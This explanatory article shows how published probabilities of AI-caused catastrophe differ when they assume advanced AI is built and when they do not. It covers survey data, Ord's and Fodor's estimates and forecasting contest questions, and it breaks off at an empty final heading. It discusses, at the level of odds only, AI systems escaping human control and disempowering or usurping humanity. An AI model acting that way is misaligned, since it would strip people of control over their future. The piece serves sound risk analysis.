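# Probabilities of AI Catastrophe: Estimates That Assume Advanced AI Is Built and Estimates That Include the Chance It Is Not

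## What the two kinds of probability say

Researchers and forecasters have published many estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Conditional estimates assume that a stated kind of advanced AI arrives. Unconditional estimates also account for the chance that it never arrives, or arrives too late to cause a catastrophe by the date in question.

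A hypothetical forecaster gives a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can, arrives by 2100. If it does, she gives a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe by the same date. If it does not, she gives a 0% chance of an AI catastrophe. When someone asks for her probability of catastrophe, she can truthfully answer 20%, assuming AGI arrives, or 10%, including the chance that it does not. A reader who sees her 10% beside a colleague's 20% will think she is less worried, though the colleague may hold exactly the same views.

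People who follow the subject informally call their estimates "p(doom)", a name that doesn't show which kind of probability they mean. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it for the probability of doom given AGI, which corresponds to the forecaster's 20%, but someone else could use it for her 10%.

### The law of total probability

One rule connects the two figures. Write C for the catastrophe and T for the arrival of the stated kind of AI. P(T) is then the arrival probability, and P(C | T) is the probability of C given T. The law of total probability runs:

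P(C) = P(C | T) × P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T)

To find the overall probability of catastrophe, a forecaster judges how likely catastrophe is if the AI arrives and if it does not, multiplies each judgement by the probability of that case, and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) gives the theorem in this two-case form, with the proviso that P(T) is neither 0 nor 1, because otherwise one of the conditional probabilities is undefined. For the invented forecaster, the sum is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, or 10%.

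Quick conversions keep only the first product and drop the last term. The result is exact if catastrophe without T is impossible, and close if the last term is much smaller than the first, but often it is not obvious that either condition holds. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI on any definition of it, and they name cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as areas where lesser systems could do serious damage. Language models largely drafted this RAND Corporation report, and the researchers checked it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, accepts that AI that does not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but thinks humans would find that harm much easier to notice and contain before it reached an existential scale. Dropping the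 last term is therefore easier to defend when C means extinction than when it means any disaster that kills a large share of humanity.

A forecaster can also remove the term by defining C to include only catastrophes that the stated AI causes. The resulting total is valid for those catastrophes but excludes all others.

Suppose the invented forecaster now gives a 2% chance of catastrophe from less advanced AI if AGI is not built. Her total rises only slightly, from 10% to 11%. If she also cuts her probability that AGI arrives to 5%, the first product falls to 1%. The last term, which quick conversions leave out, is then larger, at 2% of the remaining 95%, or 1.9%.

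### Where the figures meet and where they part

An unconditional estimate is a weighted average, so it always lies between P(C | T) and P(C | not T). A line of algebra gives the exact distance between the two kinds of figure:

P(C | T) − P(C) = P(not T) × [P(C | T) − P(C | not T)]

The gap between the conditional and unconditional estimates equals the chance that advanced AI is not built, multiplied by the extra risk that building it brings. The gap closes as advanced AI becomes nearly certain to be built. If that becomes doubtful, the unconditional estimate falls towards whatever risk remains without the AI. With the conditional estimate held at 20%, the forecaster's unconditional estimates would be as follows.

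| Arrival probability | Total, if there is no risk without AGI | Total, if there is a 2% risk without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| 90% | 18% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 11% |
| 10% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The choice between the two kinds of figure therefore makes little difference for someone who thinks AGI is almost certain to be built, but it matters for someone who doubts it. The table also shows why a low unconditional figure is hard to interpret alone. A total of 0.2% could come from someone who thinks AGI would be very safe, or from someone who thinks it would carry a one-in-five chance of catastrophe but is very unlikely to be built.

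### From the total back to the conditional figure

The reverse operation starts from the definition of conditional probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives as a ratio:

P(C | T) = P(C and T) / P(T)

The numerator includes only futures in which the AI is built and the catastrophe happens. A reader who has only a published total uses that total as the numerator instead. This works for the forecaster in her first state of mind because she expected no catastrophe without AGI, so dividing 10% by 50% gives her original 20%.

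When she doubts that advanced AI will be built, her total is 2.9% and her arrival probability is 5%. Dividing the first by the second gives 58%, nearly three times the 20% she believes. To get the right answer, she must first subtract the last term, 1.9%, from the total. That leaves 1%, which divided by 5% is 20%. But this requires knowing the last term, which is seldom published with the total.

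Both numbers must also come from the same person and refer to the same kind of AI and the same dates. Dividing the forecaster's 10% by a sceptic's 8% probability of arrival gives 125%, which is impossible. If the sceptic's probability were 25%, the result would be a plausible 40%, but it might not match what either person believes.

### Four different conditions

The definition of T has been vague so far. Published estimates use at least four thresholds, which differ in both what they measure and how high they are.

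A series of surveys of AI researchers uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", excluding tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, set a far lower bar, requiring only that HLMI manage most human professions about as well as a typical person.

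AGI is defined even more loosely. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) gives both OpenAI's definition, autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Microsoft's description of a point at which AI can match humans at all tasks. OpenAI's definition sets a higher standard for each task but covers fewer tasks than Microsoft's. Neither specifies whether the human in the comparison is the best available, an average one or someone picked at random. For a 2022 forecasting exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute used a third definition, which Hadshar reproduces, under which AGI exists when cheap AI systems can fully substitute for human labour, or when AI brings about a comparably profound transformation.

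Because the term is used so loosely, people can disagree about whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition, test or threshold. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observed the same month that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others present systems still lack essential faculties. For anyone who thinks AGI already exists, an estimate that assumes AGI is built is the same as one that includes the chance it is not.

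Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later writers have wanted a measurable definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's version requires a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers to test whether AI can do half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. *Defining Unpacking Transformative AI* points out that some people use the term for changes on the scale of electricity and others for something much more drastic.

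Carlsmith notes that AI that disempowered all of humanity would count as transformative in Karnofsky's sense, which is defined by effects. This catastrophe therefore cannot happen without transformative AI, so the last term of the law is zero by definition. Under the output test, that term can be above zero, because a catastrophe could come while the economy was growing at its ordinary rate.

APS systems are a category Carlsmith defined, named for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense but is not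 an APS system because its model covers only the game.

An APS system need not be AGI and could be useless at most jobs. HLMI would not guarantee APS systems either, because machines without agentic planning might do all or most of the work. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously.

A high capability threshold, such as HLMI, leaves more of the dangerous systems below it, which makes the last term harder to drop. A low threshold includes more of them, but it also includes systems that pose little threat, which lowers the conditional estimate. Carlsmith says that he deliberately erred on the low side, and that he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

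### Feasible, built, built by 2070, built without restraint

Even with the kind of AI settled, a condition can ask for different things to have happened to it.

"Feasible" means that somebody could build it. Grace and colleagues counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage it in under a year if it chose to, and they told respondents to ignore whether it would. Their definition of HLMI includes a similar instruction, "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their forecast of dates is also conditional. But when they asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, they told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. To combine the two answers, a reader must estimate the chance that somebody builds what has become feasible, and allow for wars or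 other disruptions that might stop the research. Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems become possible and financially feasible by 2070, and he treats the incentive to build them as a separate premise.

"Built by 2070" adds a deadline, and it is a different date from the horizon, the date by which the catastrophe must have happened to count. Hadshar describes questions that assumed AGI by 2070 and asked about extinction by 2100 and by 2200. With such a condition "not T" no longer means a world without AGI. It includes worlds where AGI arrives in 2071, with decades left before the horizon, and the last term has to carry the danger in those worlds as well. (A finer calculation would spread the arrival probability over individual years.)

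"Built without restraint" is narrower again. It supposes that developers press on with no pause, treaty or law to hold them back.

Suppose the invented forecaster again expects no catastrophe without AGI, and thinks AGI has a 62.5% chance of becoming feasible by 2100 and an 80% chance of being built if it does. Together these give her original 50% chance that AGI is built. She also thinks that restraint helps, and that early arrival is worse than late because it leaves more time for disaster before 2100.

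| Condition | Chance that it holds | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| AGI becomes feasible by 2100 | 62.5% | 16% |
| Someone builds AGI by 2100 | 50% | 20% |
| Someone builds AGI by 2070 | 30% | 25% |
| Someone builds AGI by 2100, without restraint | 25% | 30% |
| No condition | – | 10% |

All five figures in the last column describe the same set of beliefs. Multiplying across either of the first two rows gives her total of 10%. Multiplying across the third or fourth gives 7.5%, because the other 2.5 points come from worlds where AGI arrives after 2070 or under restraint. Dividing her 10% by the 30% chance of AGI by 2070 would give 33%, but her estimate of the risk if AGI arrives by then is 25%.

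Published figures mostly summarise a group's answers, so they also depend on whether the summary is a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The mean is their sum divided by their number, and a few very high answers can raise it considerably. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. The law of total probability holds within one person's beliefs but does not carry over to group medians. Suppose three forecasters give arrival probabilities of 90%, 20% and 50%, with conditional estimates of 2%, 10% and 40% in the same order. Multiplying the median arrival probability (50%) by the median conditional estimate (10%) gives 5%. The forecasters' own totals, leaving out any risk without the AI, are 1.8%, 2% and 20%, with a median of 2%.

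## Surveys that ask AI researchers to assume human-level AI

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom set the pattern for these surveys in 2012 and 2013, when they asked experts to assume that advanced AI would exist and say how it would turn out for humanity. They invited about 550 people. Of the 170 who answered, 72 had attended two conferences on AGI in Oxford, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, 26 belonged to the Greek association for AI, and 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

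Müller and Bostrom set a low bar for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), requiring only typical human performance in most professions. They asked when HLMI would become 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, and respondents could choose a year or tick "never". They later asked all respondents, including any who had ticked "never", to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Respondents gave an average of 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 24% among the AGI conference-goers, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the members of the Greek association.

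Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when they averaged the arrival dates, so those dates reflect only people who named a year. The 18% includes people who answered "never", who were judging the effects of a machine they did not expect to be built. Multiplying the two results therefore combines one group's arrival dates with a slightly different group's risk estimates.

Respondents could also tick "never" without ruling out HLMI. Someone who ticked it for the 90% level might still think HLMI is 80% likely to arrive eventually. Two people ticked it for the 10% level, seven for the 50% level and 28 for the 90% level. The other 142 respondents thought the probability of HLMI would eventually reach 90%, so for them the chance of a catastrophe from HLMI at any time in the future is at least nine-tenths of the conditional estimate. For most of the people who gave it, the 18% is therefore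 close to an unconditional estimate with no deadline, but it could be much further from one with a deadline of 2050 or 2100.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, adopted the format and has used it in four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The latest, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 and reports answers collected in December 2024. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio. The mean was 18.3%. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey.

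These are the most recent figures in the series, and neither the 10% nor the 18.3% assumes that HLMI arrives. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also uses the median of 10% and a mean of 18% to represent the survey. The estimate that does assume HLMI comes from a separate question, which AI Impacts has asked since 2016.

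That question, hereafter the HLMI question, begins: "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom had equated "extremely bad" with existential catastrophe, but AI Impacts changed the label to give human extinction only as an example, so a respondent could also count a terrible future in which people survive.

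*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, which had 352 respondents. The median probabilities were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for on balance good, 20% for neutral, 10% for on balance bad and 5% for extremely bad. These add up to only 80%, although each respondent's answers had to total 100%, because the median for each outcome can come from a different person. No respondent gave all five medians as their answers, which matters when the 5% for extremely bad is quoted alone as "what AI researchers think".

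The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was again 5% among the 738 respondents in 2022 and the 2,778 in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a median of 2% from a different team's 2019 survey, which asked machine-learning researchers about HLMI. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

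From 2022 onwards, AI Impacts also asked directly about extinction. In the general question, it asked how likely "future AI advances" are to wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly lasting and serious way. (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study, adapted this question for an audience at Harvard.) The loss-of-control question replaces "future AI advances" with human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The 100-year question, added in 2023, repeats the general question but counts only outcomes within the next 100 years. AI Impacts did not tell respondents to assume that HLMI exists in any of the three questions, which it randomly assigned to different respondents.

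| Question in 2023 | Assumes HLMI | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI question ("extremely bad") | Yes | None | About 2,700 | 5% | 9% |
| General question | No | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss-of-control question | No | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year question | No | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

### Why the medians match

Three of the four medians are 5%, even though the questions differ in whether they assume HLMI and whether they set a time limit. Perfectly consistent respondents could have produced the same medians, so the medians don't show that researchers ignored the assumption.

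If a researcher gives a 95% chance that HLMI ever arrives, a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, and no chance if it does not, her unconditional estimate is 4.75%. Almost anyone would round that to 5%. A limit of 100 years changes little, because respondents in 2023 expected HLMI to be 50% likely by 2047, which leaves more than seven decades for a later arrival to count. The two kinds of estimate should differ noticeably only for people who think HLMI may never arrive or may take more than a century. A survey could test whether respondents notice the assumption by using a much closer deadline, such as 2040, in the question that does not assume HLMI.

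Rounding also hides small differences. People tend to answer questions like these with 1%, 5% or 10%, and rarely with 4% or 7%. The median therefore stays at 5% as opinions shift, then jumps to 10% once more than half of respondents give at least that figure. Grace and colleagues found that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 37.8% on the HLMI question to 51.4% on the loss-of-control question, the only one where it exceeded one half. If ten of the 661 people who answered that question had written 5% instead of 10%, its median would have dropped below 10%.

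The same thing probably explains the rise in the general question's median from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In Portfolio's combined results for all three extinction questions, 51% of respondents in 2024 put the chance at 10% or more, barely enough for a median of 10%. Researchers had become somewhat more worried, but by much less than the medians suggest.

Differences between respondents are unlikely to explain the 2023 results. About 2,700 of the 2,778 respondents answered the HLMI question and 2,637 answered one of the extinction questions, so nearly everyone answered both kinds. AI Impacts also assigned the extinction questions at random. With several hundred people in each group, chance could move a mean by a percentage point or two, but it is very unlikely to move one from 9% to 16.2%.

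The difference between the means is much harder to explain than the match between the medians. The mean was 9% when the question assumed HLMI and 16.2% when it did not. If respondents think HLMI adds to the danger, their unconditional estimates should be no higher than their conditional ones, and the same goes for the means. If both questions covered the same catastrophe and respondents were consistent, the average risk in a world without HLMI would have to be well above 9%. That would imply that building HLMI makes catastrophe less likely, which few people who worry about AI believe.

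More likely, the two questions measure different things. The extinction questions count severe disempowerment, which a respondent to the HLMI question might have put under "on balance bad". They also count harm from AI that falls short of HLMI. The answer format may matter too. Respondents to the HLMI question divide 100% among five outcomes, three of which are neutral or good, while respondents to the general question give a single number without seeing any alternatives. Someone with no firm opinion who leans towards an even split would tend towards 20% on the HLMI question and 50% on the general one. We can't tell from the totals how much each of these differences contributes. Comparing each person's two answers would help, and AI Impacts has the data to do this.

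Whatever the cause, subtracting one survey answer from the other does not measure the effect of assuming HLMI. Subtracting the medians would give an effect of zero, and subtracting the means would suggest that assuming HLMI arrives makes catastrophe less likely.

### The narrower question with the higher answer

Extinction caused by humans losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the probability in the loss-of-control question cannot be higher than the probability in the general question. Yet in 2023 the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10%, against 5% for the general question, and the mean was also higher.

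The same thing had happened in 2022, when 149 people answered the general question, again with a median of 5%, and 162 answered the loss-of-control question, again with a median of 10%. Grace offered two explanations when she published those results. One was noise, since different random groups had answered the two questions. The other was the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture, which can make a detailed story seem more probable than a vague one that includes it. Most people already associate AI causing extinction with humans losing control of their machines, which is more specific than extinction caused by "AI advances".

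With about 150 people in each group, it was reasonable to guess that the pattern was noise. That explanation became less convincing when the pattern appeared again in 2023 in groups four and nine times as large, although much of the gap's size is still due to rounding. The heuristic is consistent with the results from both years, but neither survey tested it directly.

The wording offers another possible explanation. The loss-of-control question asks about human inability to control "future advanced AI systems", which implies that such systems will exist. Some respondents may have taken that for granted when estimating the risk, while those who saw the phrase "future AI advances" may have allowed for the chance that the advances turn out to be minor. The loss-of-control question would then be partly conditional, even though it never uses the word "assume". The published figures don't show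 how many respondents read it that way. A version that first asked whether such systems will be built would settle this.

### Turning the 5% into a figure for 2100

The HLMI question sets no time limit, so its 5% is not a probability of catastrophe by 2100. Estimating that probability requires multiplying the 5% by the probability that HLMI arrives by 2100, which the 2023 survey also reports.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and others for its probability within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

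A simple curve comes close to both points. Suppose that the chance of HLMI not having arrived halves every 24 years, starting from 100% in 2023. That gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2047 and an 11% chance by 2027. By 2100, 77 years will have passed, or about 3.2 halvings, which leaves an 11% chance that HLMI has not arrived and an 89% chance that it has. The estimate is then:

5% × 89% ≈ 4.5%

The conversion lowers the original figure by half a percentage point, but it needs a long list of assumptions:

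- The median respondent on risk can be paired with the combined forecast of dates, as though one person held both views. (A later section explains why medians cannot simply be multiplied.)
- Someone builds HLMI as soon as it becomes feasible.
- No war or other disaster interrupts research.
- "Extremely bad" means an existential catastrophe, although AI Impacts gave extinction only as an example.
- HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives.
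- If a catastrophe follows HLMI, it happens by 2100.
- AI that falls short of HLMI cannot cause an existential catastrophe.
- The simple curve still holds after 2047.

If the other assumptions hold, the answer lies between 2.5% and 5% whether or not the last one is right. The probability that HLMI has arrived cannot fall over time, so if it is 50% by 2047, it must be between 50% and 100% by 2100. The true average of the respondents' curves probably rises more slowly than the simple curve after 2047, because a few respondents expect HLMI much later. The 4.5% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

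The delay between HLMI's arrival and a catastrophe has a moderate effect on the estimate. The HLMI question is about impact "in the long run", and a machine that arrives in 2095 might not cause a catastrophe until after 2100. If every catastrophe took 20 years to unfold, only arrivals by 2080 would count. Under the simple curve, the chance of arrival by then is 81%, and the estimate becomes 4%.

The wording of the arrival question can make a larger difference. AI Impacts asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it calls full automation of labour. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, nearly 70 years later than the equivalent forecast for HLMI. Yet a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues called the gap surprising and said they did not know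 its cause.

They also found that the dates depended on how they asked for them. People who named a year for each probability put the 50% date for HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. With the 5% held fixed and the same kind of curve, the different forecasts give these results:

| 2023 arrival forecast | 50% likely by | Chance of arrival by 2100 | Converted estimate |
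|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, respondents name the years | 2040 | 96% | 4.8% |
| HLMI, both ways of asking combined | 2047 | 89% | 4.5% |
| HLMI, respondents give the probabilities | 2057 | 79% | 4% |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 | 44% | 2.2% |

The bottom row is less reliable than the others, because respondents gave the 5% for HLMI and might have given a different number for full automation of labour. But if the two terms describe the same machine, the change of wording alone halves the estimate. The problem remains in the 2024 survey, where respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098, a gap of 56 years.

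Respondents to the 100-year question gave an unconditional estimate directly, so their answers provide a rough check on the conversion. Their median was 5%, close to the converted 4.5%, but the means differ more. Multiplying the HLMI question's mean of 9% by the chance that HLMI arrives within 100 years, which is 94% on the simple curve, gives 8.5%, compared with a mean of 14.4% for the 100-year question. The agreement between the medians is therefore due in large part to respondents' habit of writing 5%, and does not confirm that the conversion works.

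### Who answers, and how much the wording matters

AI Impacts had a 15% response rate for its 2023 survey. For the 2024 survey, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%). It kept 1,580 of these responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

When Grace shared the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a commenter called lilly argued that the low response rate could distort them. Many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, lilly wrote, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently if they had. The commenter accepted that Grace's team had taken steps against this bias. The team had offered payment and said little in the invitation about the survey's topic, so that strong opinions about risk would have less influence on who took part. It also compared response rates across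 groups of researchers and found that most were similar.

Those steps help, but they do not fully answer the objection. The survey team can see a researcher's career stage or country before she replies, but not her opinion about extinction. Two groups could respond at the same rate while only the more worried members of each took part. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, the 2024 survey shows that around 760 researchers with papers at leading venues put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. That is a large number of worried, informed people, but we cannot infer from it what the typical researcher thinks.

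The bias could also affect the dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, who would presumably expect HLMI sooner. In a conversion, too many optimists would raise the arrival probability and too many worriers would raise the conditional estimate, so both errors would push the result up. The make-up of the sample does affect the dates, since respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

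Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on who is surveyed. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, AGI conference-goers gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while the most-cited authors gave it 8%, close to the 9% that AI Impacts found for "extremely bad" in 2023. AI Impacts recruits from general AI venues, which avoids relying on people who already had a special interest in AGI. But frontier AI companies publish less at those venues than they used to, and the AI Impacts team thinks their researchers are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio.

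Grace replied to critics at more length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that misunderstandings had led people to underrate the survey's methods, and acknowledged that her terse write-up of the 2022 survey may have contributed. AI Impacts keeps the survey short by giving many of its questions to random subsets of respondents. Only 162 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the loss-of-control question, and most of the others never saw it, though readers could easily assume they refused to answer.

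The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the definition of HLMI a very high bar because it includes physical work as well as intellectual tasks. A system could be extremely dangerous long before it could do a plumber's job for less money. A conversion based on HLMI leaves out that danger, and one based on Müller and Bostrom's lower bar would leave out less of it.

Some critics point to research in which AI researchers rarely mention extinction. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% or 10% chance and still be more concerned about misinformation, perhaps because she thinks it is already happening. But it does suggest that many of the probabilities come from people who had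 not thought much about the subject before they were asked for an estimate.

Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill in forecasting, and say that the respondents' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. The 2024 survey was also more than 18 months out of date when it appeared. Arrival forecasts can become outdated quickly: between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years closer. The conditional median, however, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Changes in the arrival forecast hardly affect an estimate for 2100, because HLMI was already likely to arrive by then. They would greatly affect an estimate for 2040, so anyone converting the 5% to that date should use the newest forecast available.

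## Ord's one in ten and the Future Fund's prize questions

Survey respondents gave arrival dates and risk estimates in separate answers and left readers to combine them, but the philosopher Toby Ord combined his own into one unconditional estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's future, he gave a one-in-ten chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. That is more than half of the one-in-six chance he gave to existential catastrophe from all causes.

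Ord's rough explanation of his one-in-ten estimate starts from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one-in-two chance that AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task will arrive in the coming century. Dividing one in ten by one in two gives an implied conditional estimate of 20%. Ord gave a matching figure in a 2020 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he put humanity's chance of coming through the arrival of such AI still in charge of its future at 80%. His calculation is the same as the invented forecaster's in the first section, but with a horizon of 2120 instead of 2100.

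Ord's one-half probability that advanced AI arrives is partly his own judgement. He cited the first AI Impacts survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061. He added in a note that researchers asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a 50% chance by 2138. His horizon ends between those dates. If he had relied only on the task forecast, his probability of arrival would have been well above one half. At 80%, for example, the same one-in-five risk would have given a total risk of 16%.

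Ord also warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, that means a range of about 3% to 30%. If the chance that advanced AI arrives stays at one half, the conditional estimate ranges from about 7% to 60%.

Michael Aird pointed out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that it isn't entirely clear what Ord counted as unaligned AI. Aird's list of possibilities included AI that ignores its operators' wishes, AI that obeys a malicious operator, and systems with no goals of their own that upset something like nuclear strategy as a side effect. Systems of this last kind need not outperform humans at almost everything. If Ord counted them, part of his 10% comes from worlds without advanced AI, and dividing all of it by one half gives too high a conditional estimate. The error is probably small, since Ord wrote mostly about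 AI seizing control and split the figure the same way in the interview.

### A critic with the same arrival probability

James Fodor, who wrote a long critique of Ord's book, put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord did. He multiplied four numbers:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

The 0.5 is the chance that somebody develops AI able to outperform humans in essentially all activities. The other three are the chances that this AI gains the power to usurp humanity, that it has a reason to do so, and that it then either wipes people out or keeps its dominance permanently. Fodor and Ord both put the chance of such AI arriving at 0.5, so they differ only in the conditional estimate, which is one in a thousand for Fodor and one in five for Ord.

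The totals alone don't show this, and Fodor's essay could easily leave the opposite impression. He argued at length that AI researchers have no special skill at predicting when machines will match people, and that the deep learning of the time had basic limitations. Yet he still rated the arrival of such machines about as likely as not, so those arguments do nothing to bring his total below Ord's.

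The low total comes from his three other arguments. On power, he observed that Stalin and Genghis Khan rose by winning loyalty and taking over existing institutions, which takes more than intelligence. On motive, he thought Ord had assumed a machine that maximises a reward, whereas AI might settle for good-enough outcomes, or might be a simulated human brain that people could raise much like a child. On permanence, he argued that an AI's values could change over time, as people's do.

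The last of the three is the hardest to accept at 10%. It applies only after an AI has both the power and the motive to dominate humanity, and it includes extinction, which no later change of values could undo. Raising it to 50% brings Fodor's total to 0.25%, still only a fortieth of Ord's. Fodor said his numbers should not be taken very seriously and that he gave them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

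His estimate was 0.0005, but Hadshar lists it as 0.0005% in a comparison of published figures. That is a hundred times too low, apparently because someone added a percent sign.

### Two contests that kept the questions apart

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, asked separately about the arrival of advanced AI and about catastrophe if it arrives.

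Beckstead's conditional question begins "Conditional on AGI being developed by 2070" and is about the chance that humanity "will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential" because people lose control of AGI. One arrival question is "AGI will be developed by January 1, 2043", and the other changes the year to 2100. For each question, he published a starting probability and the levels to which an entrant would have to move it.

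| Question | Starting probability | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, given AGI by 2070 | 15% | Down to 7% or up to 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | Down to 10% or up to 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | Down to 30% | None |

The starting probabilities were Beckstead's own, and his colleagues did not necessarily share them. He described them as fair betting odds, meaning he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against a proposition at those odds.

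He defined AGI much as the Forecasting Research Institute did, and set the price of the AI that replaces human labour at $25 an hour or less. He also counted as AGI any AI that caused human extinction or drastically limited humanity's future, so the conditional question leaves out only the risk from AGI that arrives after 2070.

FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed. The Future Fund's team resigned, and Beckstead added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

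Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, then ran a smaller contest with $225,000 in prizes, calling it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's. Entrants chose between two questions. The first was "What is the probability that AGI is developed by January 1, 2043?" The second again assumed AGI by 2070 and asked for the probability of an "existential catastrophe due to loss of control over an AGI system". AGI meant roughly AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at about human cost or less.

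Open Philanthropy set no numerical thresholds. Its judges gave two-thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to how well it clarified the concepts. The judges already disagreed widely, with probabilities ranging from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an essay that persuaded it to adopt the views that judges at the ends of those ranges already held.

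The panel's answers can't yield an unconditional estimate for AGI by 2070, because Open Philanthropy published no arrival probability for that year. It asked about arrival only by 2043, having dropped the question about 2100. The Future Fund gave arrival probabilities for two dates, so a reader can at least estimate the probability for a year between them.

### Checking the 5.8%

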